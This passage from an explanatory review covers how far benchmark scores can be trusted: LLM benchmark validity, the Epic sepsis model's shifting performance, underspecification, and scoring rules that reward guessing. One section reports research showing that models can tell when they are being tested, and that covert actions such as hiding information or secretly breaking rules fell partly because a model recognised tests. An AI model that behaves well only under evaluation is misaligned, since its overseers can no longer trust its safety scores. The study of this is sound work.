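Modeling a separate ability for each benchmark helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. It helped most, with a gain of 0.062, for refusal paired with over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), where models that did well on one usually did badly on the other. Desai and colleagues count this as a success because designers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch what refusal benchmarks miss. But a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, could also raise one score and lower the other.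 The gain doesn't rule this out, because the single-ability formula cannot represent an inverse relationship. A developer should look at both scores whichever explanation is right.

### The effect of the answer format

The way a benchmark's questions are posed and marked sometimes predicts its agreement with other benchmarks better than the concept it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues tested this on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which they grouped into three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model marked the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared.

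The influence of a benchmark's concept is hard to separate completely from that of its format, because benchmarks for the same concept often use the same format. SGBench, a refusal benchmark, has a multiple-choice version whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of refusal benchmarks with free answers. Similarly, a bias benchmark's results for gender resembled its own results for race more than they resembled another bias benchmark's results for gender.

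Desai and colleagues then looked at individual benchmarks that might not measure the concept they name. In BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, one question states that a woman and a man often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reads carelessly, and a biased model that reads carefully could still answer correctly.

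Accuracy on BBQ had an average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Earlier research on different data had suggested the same pattern, which makes the finding more convincing. It matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. They report BBQ's separate bias score less often.

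The evidence is a little weaker for DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict from a person's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. It penalises models whose predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may produce larger differences, and rankings on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias. But Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis after seeing the correlations, then tested it on the same data, so the reported *p*-value of 0.002 is too low.

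### Do benchmark scores predict other tasks?

Benchmarks might agree only because they share the same faults. Predictive validity is a stricter requirement, because a score has to forecast a result outside the test. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) studied this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, using 23 openly available models from six families. They chose four popular multiple-choice benchmarks: WinoGrande (working out who or what an ambiguous word refers to), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), Social IQA and Physical IQA. They also included a revised version of each, in which other researchers had removed or reworded bad questions.

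The scores correlated strongly and consistently with results on only two of eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. The two were False Beliefs, which concerns what a character mistakenly thinks, and TRIP, which involves keeping track of physical changes. For several tasks the correlations were weak, and for implied meanings some were negative.

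On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a downstream task by six places. Ranking the 23 models at random would give an average difference of about 7.7 places, so overall the benchmarks were little help in choosing a model for these tasks. Typically, about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

The revised benchmarks predicted these tasks no better than the originals did. Fixing bad questions hardly changed how most of them ranked the models. WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, did change the ranking, but it made prediction worse. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. The rewording may have removed shortcuts that some models relied on, which would be an improvement by other standards.

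Gevers and Daelemans tested whether the successful predictions had anything to do with common sense by controlling for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, covering grammar, mathematics and science. No correlation remained statistically significant, but with only 23 models and that many controls, this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. In another test, they fitted a prediction rule on five model families and applied it to the sixth. For accuracy on False Beliefs, the best rule that used commonsense scores had an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.48. Without those scores, the *R*<sup>2</sup> was −0.28, worse than predicting the average. Commonsense scores therefore helped somewhat to predict results for unfamiliar models, but only on certain tasks. On the whole, benchmarks and tasks from matching domains also correlated less than mismatched ones, contrary to what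 the benchmarks' labels suggested.

The downstream tasks are a modest stand-in for real use. They too are multiple-choice tests, some of them very short. One has 31 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%. Such noise lowers correlations even when the underlying abilities match. If *r<sub>x</sub>* and *r<sub>y</sub>* are the reliabilities of two tests (the shares of the variation in their scores that are not noise), then

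$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_x\,r_y}$$

Two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only 0.67 if their reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.5. Some of the weak correlations may come from short tests, but noise alone would not produce consistently negative ones.

### A general factor behind the scores

If nearly all capability benchmarks agree with one another, a few hidden abilities, or even one, may explain most of the scores. Psychologists look for such abilities with factor analysis. In its simplest form,

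$$\mathbf{x} = L\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

where **x** lists one model's scores on all the benchmarks, **f** lists its hidden abilities, *L* gives the weight of each ability in each benchmark, and **e** contains errors specific to each benchmark. Ideally, mathematics benchmarks would depend mainly on one ability and history benchmarks on another.

In practice, a single factor tends to explain most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a study of 591 models in which one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In that study the factor was called "Artificial General Ability", after the general intelligence factor that psychologists find in people. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size. He analysed the accuracy of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench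 Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A standard factor analysis again produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across the groups. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns then added model size to the analysis and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve, since accuracy levels off near random guessing and near 100%. This version produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He interprets the first as roughly simple counting and parsing, the second as roughly reasoning and intuition about meaning, and the third as roughly keeping track of many steps. He concludes that model size had created the false appearance of a general factor.

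His own results only partly support this. When he used the curve but left size out, the three factors' shares barely changed (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but other measures of fit got slightly worse. The new method had a lower average error on unseen tasks than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it.

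The factor can be real even if it is linked to model size, since larger models may be better at most things. Over half the variation in the factor was unrelated to size, and after Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

### Why correlations are hard to interpret

When one factor dominates benchmark scores, it is hard to tell whether two benchmarks measure different things. Suppose reasoning and knowledge scores each consist of a model's general strength plus a separate, independent skill, and that general strength has four times the variance of either skill. The two scores will correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, although they measure different skills. Among models of equal general strength, the correlation would be zero. Desai and colleagues tested open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts),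 along with commercial ones, and they acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor. Reasoning and knowledge may be more distinct among the few leading models that a buyer would compare.

Low correlations between the parts of a test don't always count against it. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Those signs don't have to rise and fall together for the total to be useful. A safety score could reasonably combine privacy, refusal and fairness in the same way, as long as its makers said so and published the separate results. Correlations are a better check on benchmarks that claim to measure a single ability.

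The models are also not independent of one another, whereas people who take a psychological test usually are. Many models share an architecture, training data or a parent model. If 4,000 models on a leaderboard were minor variations on 50 originals, they would provide little more information than 50 models, but ordinary statistical formulas would treat them as 4,000 independent models. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families, and Gevers and Daelemans by testing their rule's predictions on a family they had not used to fit it. Neither method can correct for similarities between families trained on much the same web pages.

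## How test data differ from the conditions of use

A benchmark that measures the right concept may still mislead a user whose cases differ from those in the benchmark. Researchers seldom check for this. Of the 195 papers with model evaluations in Hutchinson and colleagues' sample, 175 tested on data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind of test data. Yet *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* reports that new methods often disappoint even on datasets similar to those in the papers that introduced them.

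### Weighting

Most benchmarks count every test case equally, so the score mainly reflects the common cases. A user may care far more about the rare ones. Suppose common cases make up 95% of the data, and each error on the other 5% costs 20 times as much as an error on a common case. The expected cost per case is

$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_g s_g\,c_g\,e_g$$

where *s<sub>g</sub>* is the share of cases in group *g*, *c<sub>g</sub>* is the cost of an error there, and *e<sub>g</sub>* is the model's error rate. A plain average sets every cost to 1.

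| | Errors on common cases | Errors on rare cases | Plain average | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 0.319 |
| Model Y | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 0.138 |

Model X would lead the benchmark, but its errors cost the user more than twice as much as model Y's. Model Y is cheaper whenever an error on a rare case costs more than 1.9 times as much as one on a common case, so the user doesn't need to know the ratio of 20 precisely.

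But the weighted score is less certain than the plain average because it depends mostly on a few rare cases, like the hospital's 200 sick patients. Benchmark designers can collect extra rare cases and then weight each group by its true share.

The AUC can hide the same problem. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial tool that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model's second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where clinicians were not shown the scores. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients who went from the emergency department to a hospital bed. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had left the emergency department without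 a hospital stay. Most of the comparisons behind the 0.89 were therefore between a septic patient and someone well enough to leave. Telling those two apart is much easier than finding the septic patient on a ward of sick people.

### Choosing cases backwards from the outcome

Someone who builds a test from old records knows how each case ended. If this knowledge affects which cases they include, the test no longer resembles real use. Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, measured this effect at a New York hospital. They trained two models of the same type to predict whether a patient would die or enter hospice care within a year, each on a different selection of admissions from 2013 to 2016.

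The backwards design started from each patient's death, or from the last visit if no death was on record, and kept only the admission closest to 12 months before that date. This left 23,579 of 98,946 candidate admissions. The forwards design included admissions as they occurred and followed each for a year, which left 92,148. The researchers then tested the model from each design on admissions from 2017, and the table gives the AUCs.

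| Design | Random test set | Test set from 2016 | Admissions in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards from the outcome | 0.895 | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| Forwards from admission | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.883 |

The two models looked about equally good on the random test sets because each set had been selected in the same way as its training data. The backwards design overstated the AUC in 2017 by 0.063, compared with 0.022 for the forwards design. The backwards design had left out awkward cases, such as patients who died within days of an admission and had no earlier stay. Its dates also differed between the groups, with deaths spread fairly evenly over the four years and survivors' last visits clustered towards the end. Anything that changed over the period, such as a new laboratory test, could therefore have helped the model to tell the groups apart.

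The forwards model was also trained on almost five times as many admissions, which probably explains part of its lead in 2017. The 2017 data differed from the conditions of use too, because Major and colleagues left out patients whose outcome a year later was unknown. Nobody knows how well either model did on these patients. Leaving them out removed about 39% of that year's admissions and raised the death rate to 13.7%, compared with 8.5% over the whole five years.

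A model's performance also depends on when it makes its prediction. A hospital mortality model described in *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* had an AUC of 0.91 on past records and 0.89 in live use just before patients left the hospital. At an early point in the stay, which the study calls "Door + 4", its AUC was 0.77. Readers given only the first figure would not know how well the model performs early in the stay, when doctors can do more with the prediction.

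### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes widely used medical records software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

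The external validation found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the septic patients. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. An early warning could have made the most difference for these patients.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains why his team's results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after the intervention. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise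 and not very meaningful clinically.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system showed how much the timing of predictions mattered. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's AUC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicions, which would mean that it did well mostly when doctors no longer needed a warning.

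Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had retrained the model. The last two rows use the threshold at which the model caught 60% of septic patients at each site.

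| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold on the 0–100 score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version improved on the old one at every site, and its AUC barely fell when the researchers removed predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate blood test (often used for suspected sepsis). But the study excluded between 10% and 30% of the septic visits, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Its definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counted as healthy,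 like the missed cases at clinic B.

When a model scores patients repeatedly, its measured performance depends heavily on how researchers summarise the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the same 31,951 stays in two ways. They first gave each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else, and the AUC was 0.86. When they instead judged the predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. When they also silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53.

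The first method uses the time of onset to choose a septic patient's score, though nobody knows that time in advance, and it ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. Unequal lengths of stay also distort the comparison. The model makes a prediction every 15 minutes, so an eight-hour window contains 32 predictions, while a patient without sepsis who stayed for the median of 4.7 hours would have about 19. If all the scores were random numbers, the septic patient would still have the higher maximum with a probability of 32/(32 + 19), or 63%. The advantage would be reversed for a patient without sepsis who stayed 30 hours, and a single AUC combines all these comparisons.

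The AUC of 0.62 may be too low for other hospitals. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Both studied versions retrained on local records, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. They also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model could not raise its AUC just by giving higher scores early in the stay, when most sepsis began. Their study is a preprint from a single health system.

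### Equal scores, different models

Two models can score the same on a test and behave differently elsewhere. Suppose one version of the hospital's screening model relies on signs of disease in an image, while another also relies on marks left by a scanner that the hospital reserves for its sickest patients. The two may be equally accurate on held-out records from that hospital, but the second will do worse at a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody.

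D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use. They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which an infected person infects *β* others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

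$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 and with *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10. Early case counts cannot distinguish between the two pairs, but at the peak about 15% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and 30% with the second. Collecting more early counts would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise.

The researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions. The researchers found similar effects in medical models, including one that checked retinal images for diabetic eye disease and was tested on images from a type of camera absent from its training data.

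McCoy, Min and Linzen reported an extreme case from language processing in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

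A benchmark cannot be used to choose between models that differ only on cases that are rare or absent in its data. A larger test set from the same source has the same gap. If two models have the same expected error on data from that source, their ranking is due to chance.

Even so, a model with a large lead on a benchmark often keeps some of that lead on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image models and found that accuracy on new data usually rose closely in step with accuracy on the original test, as it had on the recreated ImageNet test set. But Teney and colleagues (2022) found real datasets, including microscope slides of tissue from several hospitals, on which the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. The model with the best score at the original hospitals could therefore be one of the worst at a new hospital.

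The hospital could test for the differences that matter by training its model several times with different random seeds and comparing the versions on images from another scanner. If the versions disagree, the original test was not enough to determine how a model would behave on those images. Training only one model could not have shown this.

### When patients or treatment change

Even a well-chosen test uses past data. When COVID-19 arrived, the patients at 24 US hospitals changed while the Epic model's software stayed the same. Its alerts rose sharply, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

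The simplest change is in prevalence. Suppose the disease becomes more common, but sick patients look the same to the model as before, and so do healthy ones. If the prevalence goes from *π* to *π′*, a calibrated prediction *p* should become *p′*:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the prevalence at the hospital rose from 2% to 4%, the odds would roughly double, and a patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of 9.7%. Doctors who kept their 5% threshold would not call back patients with a true risk between 5% and 9.7%. The AUC would not change, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not detect the problem.

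A change in case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital sees, can do the opposite. Suppose 90% of patients at one hospital have a 1% risk and the rest have a 20% risk. A model that predicts these risks perfectly has an AUC of 0.80. At a cancer centre where half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk, a model that predicts the risks perfectly has an AUC of only 0.60, because the patients are harder to tell apart. This may partly explain why the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, as Malcom describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

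For an imperfect model, case mix affects calibration as well. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 4%, a fifth had a family history of the disease and a true risk of 12%, while the others had a true risk of 2%. In a town where half of such patients had a family history, 7% would be sick, but their predicted risk would still be 4%.

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, criticise measures such as accuracy and F1 for varying with prevalence, and describe calibration as more robust and transportable. That seems too generous. Calibration carries over to the cancer centre because the model there gives each patient's exact risk, but it fails when prevalence doubles or when the model has missed an important characteristic. More broadly, though, they are right that developers should check calibration near the thresholds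 doctors use, test models at other institutions and keep monitoring them afterwards.

The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the predictions to local data, for instance by Platt scaling. In *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025), Swaminathan and colleagues argue that developers should first find out why the model is miscalibrated. The same calibration plot can have several causes, and recalibration is the right remedy for only some of them. Suppose the hospital's model predicts an 8% risk of disease for a group of patients, but the records show disease in only 4%.

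| Why the observed rate is 4% | What recalibration would do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer here | Correct the predictions | Recalibration |
| The clinic records only half its cases | Hide the missed cases | Better records |
| A new laboratory machine reads a blood marker too high | Treat a measurement fault as a lower risk | Correcting the readings |
| Doctors give these patients a preventive drug that halves their risk | Suggest that they no longer need the drug | Predicting the risk without the drug |

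In the last case, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the prediction would be accurate only while the treatment continued. With a 5% threshold, doctors would stop giving the drug, and the risk would rise back to 8%. The model would then look miscalibrated again, this time for underestimating the risk.

Looking for the cause takes staff and time, and patients may receive bad predictions in the meantime. If a model greatly overstates risk and a hospital can't soon find out why, a temporary correction may do less harm than waiting. But the hospital should first rule out problems that a correction would make worse. It could do the earlier check on clinic B's codes and find out whether treatment has changed since the years covered by the training data.

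### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently in tests than in use if it picks up clues that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Models and people both found tests easier to spot in tasks that involved acting with tools than in ordinary chats.

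A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently in one. Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of a difference in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the edited text described the situation as a test and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests.

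A little arithmetic shows what this could do to a safety score. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model recognises, *r*<sub>1</sub> its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and *r*<sub>0</sub> its rate in the others. The rate that the evaluator observes is

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose an evaluator observes bad behaviour in 1% of tests. If the model recognises 80% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those, it behaves badly in 5% of the rest. If it recognises 95%, it behaves badly in 20% of the rest. Users would face these higher rates if the model never mistook real use for a test.

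The score could also overstate the danger, because a model might behave worse in an obvious test if it treats the situation as fiction. If recognising the test makes no difference to behaviour, the 1% needs no correction, whatever the value of *a*. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the model recognised the tests and whether this changed its behaviour.

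Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, though this is difficult for dangerous situations that rarely occur. They can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count gives only a rough lower limit for *a*. Both studies examined models from 2025, and evaluators would have to measure *a* again for each new model.

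## What competition on shared benchmarks rewards

Tests also influence models that can't recognise them, because developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks and keep the highest-scoring one. Buyers then compare the finished models in the same way. Behaviours that raise scores therefore tend to spread, whether or not they help users.

### Guessing and abstaining

Most language-model benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and would do no better than chance on the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will get about 10 right and 30 wrong. Its total score depends on the penalty for each wrong answer.

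| Penalty | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

The choice between answering and abstaining follows the same rule as the hospital's decision threshold, with a wrong answer in place of a needless follow-up. If the penalty is *L*, answering pays only when the probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only above a confidence *t*, the benchmark needs a penalty of

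$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. No single penalty suits everyone, since a doctor asking about a drug dose needs a higher threshold than a student looking for essay ideas.

### Do benchmarks encourage hallucination?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on text produces hallucinations and that the usual grading helps them persist. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

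The first half of the argument concerns the initial training. The researchers compare writing a statement with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task come from error-free training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the task if it accepts each statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

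Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and *δ* measures a simple form of miscalibration. If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements on that task, and wrong statements far outnumber valid ones, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

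Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. For facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how often the next one will be new. The exact theorem also subtracts an allowance for sample size from the minimum error rate, about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with 100 million.

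The second half explains why later training doesn't remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. Developers who choose data and algorithms by these scores will tend to favour models that guess. A separate hallucination benchmark won't change that while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so the researchers want to change how the main ones are scored.

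Some of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic, since training text contains errors and a fact can usually be worded in several ways. Both should raise the error rate, so the lower limit would still hold. Defining an error is harder. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version lets the analyst decide which statements are errors.

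The simple rule about facts that appear once does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, yet models often make up references. The researchers suggest that neural networks may store such titles badly, which is consistent with their general theorem. Counting the facts that appear once is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will hallucinate.

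*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the emphasis on incentives, arguing that hallucination follows from the transformer design behind most language models and that only an added component that checks claims can eliminate it. This view is closer to that of Kalai and colleagues than it sounds, because they also expect errors from the initial training whatever the benchmarks reward. Their example of a system that never hallucinates looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know". If a checking component made a model abstain more often, binary grading would still lower its score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts both causes, arguing that technical limits set a minimum rate of hallucination and incentives raise the actual rate above it.

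Nobody has established how much lack of knowledge and incentives each contribute. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both as causes but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest response differs between them.

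### Changing the scoring rule

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty 1 |
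|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer reverses the order. Telling both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure also reversed it, with GPT-5-mini scoring 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The original lead of o4-mini came from its greater willingness to guess.

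The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table compares accuracy on the plain questions with the score when the question states a penalty of 1.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
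| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who used the penalty would adopt it. GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02 under the same penalty when the instructions didn't mention it, far below their scores when the instructions did. Some of the guessing was therefore a response to the instructions and not a fixed inability to abstain. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

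These results cover only one kind of question. Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could learn to abstain on tests with a stated penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to normal use.

Training experiments give more direct evidence that scoring rules shape models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a partial reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. This fits the results of Damani and colleagues, who used a calibration reward for a similar purpose. Neither experiment shows how much of the hallucination in commercial models comes from competition on leaderboards.

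### Rankings when wrong answers cost points

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, introduced a benchmark that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Scores on its index range from −100 to 100. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three leading models scored above zero at launch.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions they did not get right, GPT-5 answered 81% incorrectly and Grok 4 answered 64% incorrectly, and they abstained on the rest. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers and Grok 4 about 39, so their index scores differ by roughly 10 points.

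The penalty changed the leader in some of Artificial Analysis's 2026 rankings but not in others. The company updated its results as new models appeared, and the table comes from three undated copies of them.

| Newest leading model in the list | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | Claude Fable 5, 43 |
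| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |

GPT-5.5 came third on the index with a score of 20, which implies that it got about 37% of the questions wrong. In the second list, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 took the top two places on both measures. In the third list, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind GPT-6 Astra on the index, a gap too small to mean much.

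The share of wrong answers among questions a model did not get right would be a bad target on its own, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest share in the last two lists, at 1%. The index avoids this problem because a model earns points only for correct answers.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis later added the benchmark to its main index and removed three others, including the popular MMLU-Pro. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, since a model's wrong guesses now lower its developer's standing in a prominent ranking.

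### Why the top score is usually too high

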